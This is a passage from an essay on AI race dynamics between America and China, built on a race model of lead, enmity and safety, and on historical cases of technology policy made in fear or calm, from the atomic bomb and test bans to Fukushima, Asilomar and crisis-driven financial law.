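Finally, the teams cannot make binding agreements, even though both might benefit from one. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's expected payoff is 0.5 and the follower's is 0.3. If an enforceable agreement required complete precautions from both, the leader would still win and the payoffs would double, to 1 and 0.6. But high enmity, which makes the race more dangerous, can also remove the follower's reason to end it. At an enmity of 1, the follower would gain nothing by signing, because it would consider a safe victory for the leader as bad as a disaster.

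### Is there a race between America and China?

The model applies to America and China only if both are pursuing the same prize and each would mind losing it to the other. American politicians often talk as if this were obvious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. It also quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and anyone who believes that has an enmity close to 1 in the model.

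Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that such talk goes beyond the evidence. America and China compete over AI, including in chips, products and military uses, but it is a much stronger claim that the Chinese government is racing America to superintelligence in the hope of dominating the world. Rendall and colleagues similarly wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

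Their word "yet" matters because outsiders may not see a secret programme, and a government that is not racing today could start if it came to believe its rival's speeches. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that talk of a race for strategic advantage can do harm even if nobody is racing, and can also help to start a race. Suppose officials in the country behind become convinced that losing would be catastrophic, and their enmity rises from 0.4 to 1. Under the formula, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can then maintain a safety level of only 0.2 instead of 0.5, although neither country's technology has changed.

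The model takes enmity as given, but fear may increase it, since frightened people may expect worse things from a rival's victory than calm people would. If so, fear could make two governments race even if each reasoned perfectly well from its own estimate of what losing would mean.

Talk of a race can also affect safety by discouraging regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race and so protect itself. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI in 2025, supporters warned that America would lose to China without it. OpenAI and Google both stressed foreign competition when they advised the American government on its AI plans that year.

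Abiri argued that deregulation would not even produce the lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security that its supporters expect. Leads in AI don't last, according to Abiri, who cited a gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, and a country that abandons oversight becomes more exposed to cyberattacks and biological weapons.

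The quotations in Abiri's article are good evidence that politicians and companies use the race as an argument, and weaker evidence that the argument changes what they do. Companies had reasons to oppose regulation long before anyone mentioned China, and Congress did not pass the ten-year ban. Abiri's point about short leads makes racing look futile, but in the model a smaller lead also forces whoever is in front to take fewer precautions. Short leads would therefore put countries that raced anyway in more danger.

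A 2018 survey experiment by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gives some evidence of how messages about an AI race affect the public. They surveyed 2,000 Americans and gave some of them one of three arguments about AI competition with China: a nationalist argument, an appeal to common humanity, or a warning about the risks of an arms race. The first two had little effect, but the warning reduced support for investing more in military AI. Many respondents wanted both to invest more and to cooperate with China, and saw no conflict between the two.

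This result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants less rivalry, because it suggests that a nationalist message does not easily make people more hawkish. But respondents read only a short text, years before ChatGPT, and the public does not set the pace of AI development. The experiment cannot show what ten years of such messages would do, or how they affect the officials and executives who repeat them.

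### How a race could make war more likely

Tomasik feared that war would lead to an AI race, but the reverse is also possible. Rendall and colleagues identified three dangers of racing to AGI: America might lose, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of the systems the winner built.

War could become more likely because AI strength is hard to judge. A government can photograph missile silos, but it cannot easily tell how good its rival's AI is or what difference that would make in battle, so both sides might think they would win a war. Rendall and colleagues also worried that racing would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might even hand launch decisions to a machine, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

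A sudden advance could also make a government think a rival could soon find its submarines or shoot down all its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if superintelligent systems planned them. Rendall and colleagues replied that leaders who merely fear a first strike might still be quick to attack in a crisis. In that case, a mistaken belief about AI would be dangerous even if the technology never gave anyone a decisive advantage.

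They acknowledged that AGI could also help keep the peace by monitoring arms agreements or making leaders less likely to misread each other. These benefits would come mainly after someone had built trustworthy systems, but the dangers of racing come earlier.

Great-power tension could raise risks unrelated to an AI race. Stephen Clare, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that hostile powers are more likely to develop dangerous new weapons and less likely to cooperate against shared threats, even if they never fight. Ord gave similar reasons for treating great-power war as a risk factor. Clare's argument applies even when leaders judge well. Two sensible governments that distrust each other might each run a secret biological weapons programme, leaving both less safe.

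### Playing out the race

People can study the competition by playing it as a game, since nobody can rerun the real one with less enmity. In the tabletop exercise *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and AI companies over several imaginary years, choosing what to research, what to release and whom to work with. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues published the lessons that facilitators drew from 43 games over four years.

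The facilitators repeatedly saw races destabilise the imaginary world, and they thought international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements that were not always robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal. In terms of the race model, theft lets a follower shorten the leader's lead without doing the research. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game dramatically, which makes it hard to say whether calm players would have done better.

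Games like this can reveal moves that a model leaves out. The teams in Armstrong's model choose only a level of safety, but players in a game can steal, bluff, merge, or promise to slow down and then break the promise. Future officials who play can also learn how hard it is to negotiate when both sides suspect cheating.

These games cannot show how likely a real race is to end badly. The designers decide how dangerous hasty AI development is, so a catastrophe in the game partly reflects their own assumptions. Players have nothing real to lose, and some may race because it is more fun. The facilitators were also summarising their own games, and did not set out to compare high enmity with low. A better test of premise 3 would randomly assign groups to one of two versions with identical technology. Players beaten by a rival would lose nearly everything in the first version and very little in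 the second. If players in the first version cut safety more, enmity would be the likely cause.

### Talks between rivals

America and China have begun to discuss AI risks without ending their rivalry. Their governments held a first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a "mismatch" because the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) thought it remarkable that the two leading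 AI powers had gone more than two years without another official dialogue.

Alarm seems to have brought the U.S. and China back to talks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic, worried both governments and prompted quiet discussions before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Staw and his colleagues predicted that a group's response to a threat depends on where the threat comes from. This case may fit their prediction, since each government was worried about a technology as well as about the other government. Rivals probably become more hostile when they fear each other, but they may become less hostile when they fear a shared danger.

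Officials held the first new dialogue in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Within days, the two governments announced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026). The channel might stop one government from mistaking the other's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. But Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the argument Abiri described, and Trump is the person best placed to act on it. In November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

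Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They held hands and briefly hugged, but left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days earlier, America had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits would test a fragile détente. The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration on peace. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, listed its main points as UN reform, fuel, international courts and avoiding nuclear war.

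Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This could lower the risk that an automated system starts a war. Much depends on what "involved" means, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds could count as involved. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

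None of the commitments officials have announced limits how fast either country develops AI or sets a minimum safety standard for the companies developing it. They mostly reduce the chance that a race ends in an accidental war. Still, they suggest that rivals can agree on some things without first becoming friends. The rivalry over chips continued throughout, and Bessent said it would not affect the agreement on military AI.

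### The case for staying ahead

Some people accept the race model and conclude that the careful side should try to win by a large margin. Bostrom himself had favoured a long lead for the leading AI team. In the model, when enmity is 0.4, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 lets the leader take complete precautions. Bessent, too, called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

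This is a good reply if the lead comes without extra enmity and the leader uses it to improve safety. Chip controls may not meet the first condition. If they double America's lead but also double enmity to 0.8, the leader again chooses a safety level of only 0.5. Nobody has measured how much the controls have changed either quantity, so we can't tell from the model whether they help. The second condition may not hold either, because a leader in the model slows down only because it knows exactly how dangerous its AI is. A real government might treat a long lead as a reason to extend it.

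The teams in Armstrong's model all dislike disaster equally, but real governments and companies may not. If one of them would take far more care than the others with the same lead and the same enmity, that is a reason to want it ahead. But each side is likely to think it is the careful one, and Rendall and colleagues point out that anyone who starts a race for this reason may lose it.

Another objection is that enmity can be justified. Someone who expects a rival to use AI to impose a permanent tyranny, which Ord would count as an existential catastrophe, could reasonably have an enmity close to 1 even when calm. But most of what countries fear from losing is much less serious. On a scale that puts existential catastrophe at 0 and a safe victory at 1, lost exports or reduced influence should make very little difference. A government that cared mainly about such things would have a low enmity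 if it thought clearly, so in this case better judgement would reduce rivalry too.

The hardest objection to the calm thesis is that companies would keep competing even if America and China became close allies. Several of the leading companies are American, and peace with China would not stop them from losing customers to each other. Under the model's formulas, five hostile teams are dangerous whatever countries they come from. Some companies have proposed slowing down together, but each still has a reason to go faster than the others.

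Peace between governments could affect the companies indirectly, through regulation. A government can make all the companies in its country take the same precautions, so that none loses ground to a domestic rival by being careful. Governments hesitate to do this mainly because they fear a foreign competitor will get ahead, which is the reason Trump gave in September.

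## Earlier technologies decided in fear and in calm

Fear that a foreign competitor would get ahead also produced the atomic bomb. Since then, governments and scientists have made major decisions about other powerful technologies, some during scares and some in quiet times. These decisions offer a rough test of whether calm leads to better choices. For each one, we can ask how tense the moment was, who decided, what information and objections they heard, and how the decision looks now.

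### The atomic bomb after Germany's defeat

American scientists built the bomb in a hurry because they thought Germany might build one first. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) called this "the main motivation" for starting the work. By the time the report was written, on 11 June 1945, Germany had surrendered, and its scientists had apparently made much less progress than the Americans. The project continued anyway, with Japan as its target.

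While the fear lasted, it seems to have discouraged debate. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that virtually no scientist challenged the development of the bomb before Germany's defeat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, was a rare exception. Doubts spread only shortly before Hiroshima, and even then few of the scientists opposed using the bomb on Japan. This supports the idea that calm improves decisions, since people began to ask questions once the danger had passed. But their questions came too late to change much, because by then the government had a weapon almost ready to use.

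James Franck and six co-authors at the project's Chicago laboratory argued that America could not keep its lead in the next arms race by secrecy, because foreign physicists knew the basic science, or by buying up the world's uranium, because the Soviet Union surely had some. They expected other countries to start racing in earnest no later than "the morning after our first demonstration". So they proposed showing the bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island, and then offering to give it up if everyone else agreed to controls. If such an agreement was hopeless, they argued, America should keep the bomb hidden for as long as possible, because revealing it would start the race sooner.

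The Franck Report estimated in June 1945 that other countries would need three or four years to overcome America's head start. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and skill to come close to building a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

But the decision-makers had largely decided before they could read any of this. On 1 June a committee advising the Secretary of War had concluded that America should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Franck's group produced its report ten days later, and military censors inked out some of its sentences.

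The advice is much harder to judge than the forecast. Historians still disagree about whether America needed the bomb to end the war. A demonstration might not have prevented an arms race, since Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the project.

### The failure of international control in 1946

For a few months after Hiroshima, governments seriously discussed plans that they would normally have dismissed as naive. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, traced these plans through the American records. The most detailed, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, would have given a United Nations authority ownership of the world's uranium mines and control of every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would have spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be defenceless if the system collapsed. America would have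 handed over its bombs at the end of the process.

Zaidi and Dafoe attributed the interest in this plan partly to fear of atomic war and partly to the war that had just ended, which made people think ordinary politics had failed. Fear therefore made politicians consider a wider range of options, the opposite of what the psychology of threat would lead one to expect. But some of the options were terrible. Several generals and newspaper columnists wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had pacifist sympathies, called for America to threaten war.

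President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and removed the great powers' UN Security Council veto on atomic matters. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while America kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, America's ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that under the plan it would have to show both first. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that every country first destroy its bombs, within three months, and that the veto stay.

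In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that this achieved nothing, because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up.

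The Americans made plenty of mistakes. Truman read only short briefings, and Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which would have mattered little if a country had broken the agreement, because the others could have gone to war without a vote. Yet Zaidi and Dafoe doubted that better decision-making would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure America would have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. Rivalry would have created this problem even if both governments had been thinking clearly.

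Zaidi and Dafoe listed changes that might have made a difference, including fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia and leaders who worried more about an arms race. Most American officials looked no more than about ten years ahead and assumed the United States would keep its lead. They were afraid of the Soviet Union but complacent about the technology. Both were errors, and making officials calmer about everything would have reduced the fear but worsened the complacency.

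### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 frightened Washington, and several scientists and politicians demanded a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, a thousand times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers what to do. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer chaired their meeting, which lasted a single weekend at the end of October.

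None of the eight members present supported a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, although the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave it a better than even chance of working within five years. They doubted that it would do more damage per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs, and they pointed out that nobody could use it without killing vast numbers of civilians. Six wanted America to renounce it unconditionally, as a way of "limiting the fear and arousing the hopes of mankind". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, preferred to invite all countries to promise not to build one. They thought such a promise could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb and others could probably detect the test from a distance.

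Fear pushed people in different directions. Galison and Bernstein showed that the committee had endorsed slow work on the hydrogen bomb since early 1947, and that its leading members turned against the bomb only after the Soviet test. Ernest Lawrence, who ran a laboratory at Berkeley, had opposed the weapon in 1945 but campaigned for it after the test. During the war, the scientists at Los Alamos had recorded no moral doubts about the weapon. Galison and Bernstein concluded that scientists and politicians considered the hydrogen bomb far more carefully than they had the atomic bomb. Fear therefore led to the more careful debate, as one would expect if anxiety interrupts habit, although the memory of Hiroshima must also have contributed a great deal.

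The final decision was much less careful. The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against the weapon. The public knew nothing about the question until mid-November, when the *Washington Post* reported a senator's slip on television. Truman then forbade officials and scientific advisers to discuss it in public. The three senior officials he asked for a recommendation met as a group only twice. The Pentagon's liaison with the Commission admitted that military analysts had not thought deeply about how they would use the bomb. Truman approved the three officials' recommendation on 31 January 1950, in a meeting with them that lasted seven minutes.

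On the same day, Truman ordered a review of America's aims in peace and war, which led to *NSC 68*, a founding document of Cold War strategy. A government under less pressure might have reviewed its aims before deciding on the weapon.

More time might not have changed Truman's decision. Galison and Bernstein thought his own inclinations and the mood in Congress made it virtually inevitable. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73% of Americans supported the decision and 18% opposed it, though about half would have preferred to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

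The physicist Herbert York, who had directed a weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the overruled committee had been right. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If Sakharov was right, a mutual promise would probably have failed, but that does not explain why America could not spend a few months finding out. America had a large stock of atomic bombs to deter an attack. The hydrogen bomb design its scientists were considering in early 1950 might never have worked, and they did not find a practical one until 1951.

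### Closing reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Within days the German government suspended the country's oldest reactors, and by the summer parliament had voted to close all of them by 2022. Japan's reactors stopped one after another for routine inspections, and anxious local governments were reluctant to let them restart. By May 2012 none was running, although nobody had decided to shut them all down.

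The closures did harm that few people noticed at the time. Japanese power companies replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels and raised their prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people then used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. It concluded that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident itself.

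That comparison depends on which deaths one counts. In a 2020 summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, the three economists put the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Their own estimate was about 1,280 deaths from higher prices over four years, in 21 large cities with a little over a quarter of Japan's population. Deaths from higher prices exceed those from the accident only if the result for these cities also holds for the rest of the country. The journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), kept the finding about cold weather but left the comparison with the accident out of its abstract.

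The estimate has other weaknesses. The Japanese government was also urging people to save power, and the economists Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka later attributed most of the fall in electricity use to such campaigns. The government could also have subsidised heating for poor and elderly people while the reactors stayed closed. A full account would subtract any deaths that the closures prevented, since Fukushima had just shown that Japanese regulators were too relaxed about tsunamis.

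In Germany the main danger was dirtier air. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that burning more coal caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. They also considered the accidents that closing reactors might prevent, but thought a government would have to greatly overestimate that risk to find the closures worthwhile. Their estimate of deaths depends heavily on how deadly they assume small amounts of air pollution are.

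On this evidence, the closures probably did more harm than good, at least in Germany, and fear seems to have caused them. The evacuation is another example, since it apparently killed far more people than radiation is likely to, though the radiation toll would have been higher if nobody had been evacuated. However, Germany was returning to a policy it had first adopted when there was no emergency. It had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and had extended the life of its reactors only in 2010.

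### Asilomar

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments likely to be more dangerous. The following year the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued official guidelines.

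Conditions at the Asilomar conference were close to ideal for the calm thesis. There had been no accidents, companies had little money at stake, and the scientists had paused the experiments to give themselves time to think. The organisers also added a little fear. One of the four non-scientists at the meeting recalled, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), that their job was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if something dangerous escaped.

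Scientists also made up most of the meeting and set its agenda. GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's complaint that Asilomar concentrated "on the means, not the ends", and left out the genetic alteration of people. The historian Susan Wright went further, arguing in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* that the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because the meeting was meant to support an earlier decision that the National Institutes of Health would rely on voluntary controls.

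Some of the participants agreed about the facts but drew a different lesson. When many of the leaders met again 25 years later, they concluded that the conference had succeeded only because it limited itself to safety. Both sides may be right. The scientists could agree in a few days, and with some of the calm they showed at Asilomar, because they left out the subjects that people would have fought over.

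It did not last, and by 1977 Berg was in the middle of a public fight in which legislators wanted to control the research and activists wanted to ban it, according to the history of science magazine Distillations. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, dismissed the pause as "a silly emotional response". No known epidemic has come from the kind of recombinant DNA experiments that worried Berg's group, and regulators soon relaxed the rules. We can't tell from this record whether the precautions worked or the danger was always small.

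### The Biological Weapons Convention

Biological weapons were not on the agenda at Asilomar, and governments appeared to have dealt with them already. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, after advisers told him that such weapons added little for a country that had nuclear ones. In 1972, during the easing of tension known as détente, America, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons.

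The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed and then expanded its programme. From about 1974 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Some of Biopreparat's scientists used the new genetic techniques to try to make germs more dangerous. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials blamed tainted meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

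Good relations made this treaty easy to sign but no easier to enforce, and may even have made enforcement look unnecessary. A more suspicious American government might have insisted on inspections, but then there would probably have been no treaty, and inspectors would have struggled anyway to tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine factory. The convention still looks worthwhile today because it helped make biological weapons shameful and few countries are now thought to want them, but the American government trusted the Soviet Union too much when it signed.

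### A fright, then a quiet period

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 came out of both fear and calm. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and public worry about fallout grew. America, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a test ban in 1958 but could not agree about inspections. In October 1962 the Cuban Missile Crisis brought America and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The following June President Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link for emergencies. In July negotiators in Moscow settled the treaty in less than two weeks.

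They could move so quickly because they dropped the hardest part, a ban on underground tests, which would have required inspectors. The treaty banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which countries could detect from outside. Fermi and Rabi had relied on the same kind of detection in 1949.

The sequence suggests that calm helps when it comes after a fright. The fright gets leaders to take a danger seriously, and the quiet period then lets them negotiate. Without the quiet period, leaders may give the matter only a seven-minute meeting, and if nothing has frightened them, they may agree to a treaty that nobody bothers to check. International control failed in 1946 perhaps partly because the quiet period was too short. A Soviet spy scandal and a dispute over Iran had already soured relations within about seven months of Hiroshima.

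Another explanation fits the cases at least as well. What may have mattered most is how easily each country could check on the others.

| Proposal | Relations at the time | How a country could check on others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy, 1946 | Getting worse | Inspectors inside the country | No agreement |
| Promise not to build hydrogen bombs, 1949 | Hostile | Detecting tests from a distance | America never proposed it |
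| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Improving after a crisis | Detecting tests from a distance | The nuclear powers that signed largely kept to it |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Fairly good | Hardly at all | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |

The 1949 proposal would have been the best test of the two explanations, because checking was feasible but relations were bad. If Stalin had accepted the proposal and kept to it, calm would look much less important.

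A fright followed by quiet can also lead to a bad decision. In October 1924 five workers died of poisoning at an American refinery that made the lead additive for petrol. Newspapers raised the alarm, the manufacturer suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed experts, who studied the question for several months in a peaceful and prosperous country. In 1926 they found no good grounds for a ban. Leaded petrol then poisoned people around the world for decades. The experts had too little time to detect slow harm, and the industry paid for most of the research that followed.

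### Why the cases cannot settle the question

Eight decisions, counting leaded petrol, are far too few to separate the effects of fear, rivalry, secrecy and the technology itself. Writers also choose famous cases, and in those somebody was usually worried. If people in peaceful times ignored a danger and nothing happened, or if the harm built up slowly, historians may never describe it as a decision. This makes calm look better than it is, because people in calm times typically fail by overlooking something.

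Zaidi and Dafoe warned that the history of atomic control, though rich, is in one sense a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They thought it more useful to study how people reasoned and negotiated at each stage than to draw lessons from the result. They also noted that, unlike the early atomic bomb, AI is built mostly by private companies, and that its dangers are harder to picture and other countries' work on it is harder to verify. A training run leaves no fallout, so unless someone finds a good way to verify compliance, an agreement on AI might resemble the Biological Weapons Convention more than the test ban.

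Hindsight affects the verdicts too. Nobody has used a hydrogen bomb in war, which supporters of Truman's decision can credit to deterrence and critics can put down to luck. If somebody used one next year, many people would judge Truman more harshly, even though what he knew in 1950 would be the same. The verdict also depends on which goal the decision is judged against. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that people who want to disarm North Korea by force, to reach a stable balance with it, or to abolish all nuclear weapons can each claim to support arms control. The test ban succeeded as a public health measure, because fallout dropped sharply, but it did little to slow the arms race, since America and the Soviet Union each held more tests after 1963 than before.

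The strategist Colin Gray raised a different objection: arms agreements may result from peace but do little to bring it about. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, quotes a joke he often made about twentieth-century treaties: "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" According to the catalogue LibraryCat, his book *House of Cards* calls this problem the Arms Control Paradox. Countries more inclined to fight each other are less interested in limiting their weapons, so they reach agreements mainly when they need them least. For example, the great naval powers limited their battleships in 1922, when none of them wanted a war, but the limits collapsed in the 1930s because some of them had become willing to fight.

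Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, took up Gray's argument and criticised Americans for assuming that their opponents share their goals and will respond to patient reasoning. If that is right, the good decisions made in calm periods are weak evidence of what calm could do for a serious rivalry. Détente would have made the Biological Weapons Convention possible mainly because neither government thought it was giving up anything important, and the Soviet government kept its biological weapons programme despite signing.

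Gray's objection is consistent with part of the calm thesis, since he agreed that hostile governments rarely reach agreements. He denied that the agreements make much difference. His pattern also has exceptions. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes how many American supporters of binding treaties lost interest in them during the 1990s, after the Cold War ended, and turned to voluntary measures that worked faster. If countries made treaties simply because relations were good, enthusiasm for them should have grown.

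The test ban also fits Gray's argument poorly. America and the Soviet Union had nearly gone to war nine months before it, and they remained enemies for another quarter of a century, yet both kept to the ban. Gray could reply that they gave up very little, because they could continue testing underground. The American military had made continued underground testing a condition of its support.

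## The case that crises make good policy possible

Like the Partial Test Ban Treaty, many reforms have followed a disaster or a near miss. Some scholars conclude that governments deal with a serious danger only after it has hurt or frightened people. If they are right, a calmer world might judge better but still fail to pass important laws.

Premise 4 of the calm thesis holds that the benefits of calm would outweigh the resulting loss of attention and political will. The loss of political will is easier to study, because legislatures leave a record of what they passed and when. Scholars have debated that record most thoroughly in American financial law.

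### Two views of laws passed after crashes

Banner (1997) looked at 300 years of evidence in *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* and answered, "In a nutshell, crashes." Congress later followed the same pattern when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after a global financial crisis. Law professors Roberta Romano of Yale and John Coffee of Columbia drew opposite lessons from these two cases.

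Romano (2014) described a four-step pattern in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*. Congress acts during a crisis, when little is known about what went wrong. It takes solutions "off the rack" that often fit the problem poorly. Some turn out to be mistakes, because financial markets change in ways nobody can predict. The mistakes then last, because American government gives many people the power to block a repeal.

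Legislators can know all this and still go ahead. Romano explains in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that a legislator who wants to be re-elected finds it much easier to tell anxious voters that Congress has done something than that it is waiting for better information. The people with proposals ready have usually been promoting them for years, often as answers to some other problem. Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, required companies to have an auditor check their internal financial controls, a rule Congress had copied from a 1991 banking law. The rule proved very expensive for small companies, and according to Romano nobody had analysed whether it would suit companies of every size.

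Congress can also pass the hard choices to regulators, who will take the blame if things go wrong. Dodd-Frank required 398 new rules. Four years later, regulators had finished about half of them and had not yet proposed nearly a quarter of them.

Coffee (2012) argued in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that without a crash there would usually be no financial reform. Ordinary investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised, while the financial industry is small, rich and always paying attention. The economist Mancur Olson had argued that small, organised groups usually win political contests against large, scattered ones, because each member of the large group has so little to gain from joining the fight. Coffee thought a major crisis interrupts this pattern by encouraging ambitious politicians to organise the public. Once the crisis fades, the industry regains control. Regulators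 apply the law half-heartedly, and eventually legislators weaken it. Coffee called this rise and fall of regulation the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

He thought the problem was worst for systemic risk, the danger that one large bank's collapse will bring down others. Even those who usually defend investors may side with the industry, because rules that reduce systemic risk can also reduce lending and jobs. The politics of existential risk from AI look similar. The people at risk are even more scattered than investors, many of them are not yet born, and almost everyone alive wants some of the benefits that strict rules might delay.

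### How far the two agree

Romano and Coffee both think that the big financial laws follow crises and that legislators write them in a hurry. Coffee accepted that the internal controls rule had cost small companies too much.

The facts they agree on are messier than either suggested. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, traced the cycle back to 1720, when the collapse of the South Sea Company's shares supposedly provoked Parliament into banning new companies that lacked a royal charter. But Parliament passed the ban, known as the Bubble Act, in June, before the shares crashed that autumn. Coffee himself mentioned that the company had supported the act because it wanted less competition.

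A later paper of Romano's tested the connection for banking law. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, took 25 important banking laws that Congress passed between 1927 and 2010, from a list kept by a federal banking agency. Ten of them came during one of three financial crises or within two years of its end, and fifteen did not. The crisis periods cover 21 of those 84 years, so Congress passed important banking laws about twice as often in crisis periods as at other times. (Romano also found that the ten crisis laws cluster in time more than chance would predict, but that adds little, since her definition of a crisis law guarantees some clustering.)

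By 2024, Romano claimed only that Congress always responds to a financial crisis with legislation, which allows for laws passed at other times too. Ten years earlier, she had made the stronger claim that major financial laws were "invariably crisis driven". *Financial Crises and Legislation* (Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge, 2022) found that securities laws fit the crisis pattern strongly but banking laws fit it far less. Romano thought the paper's list of laws was unsuitable for testing her claim, but her own list has more laws from ordinary times than from crises.

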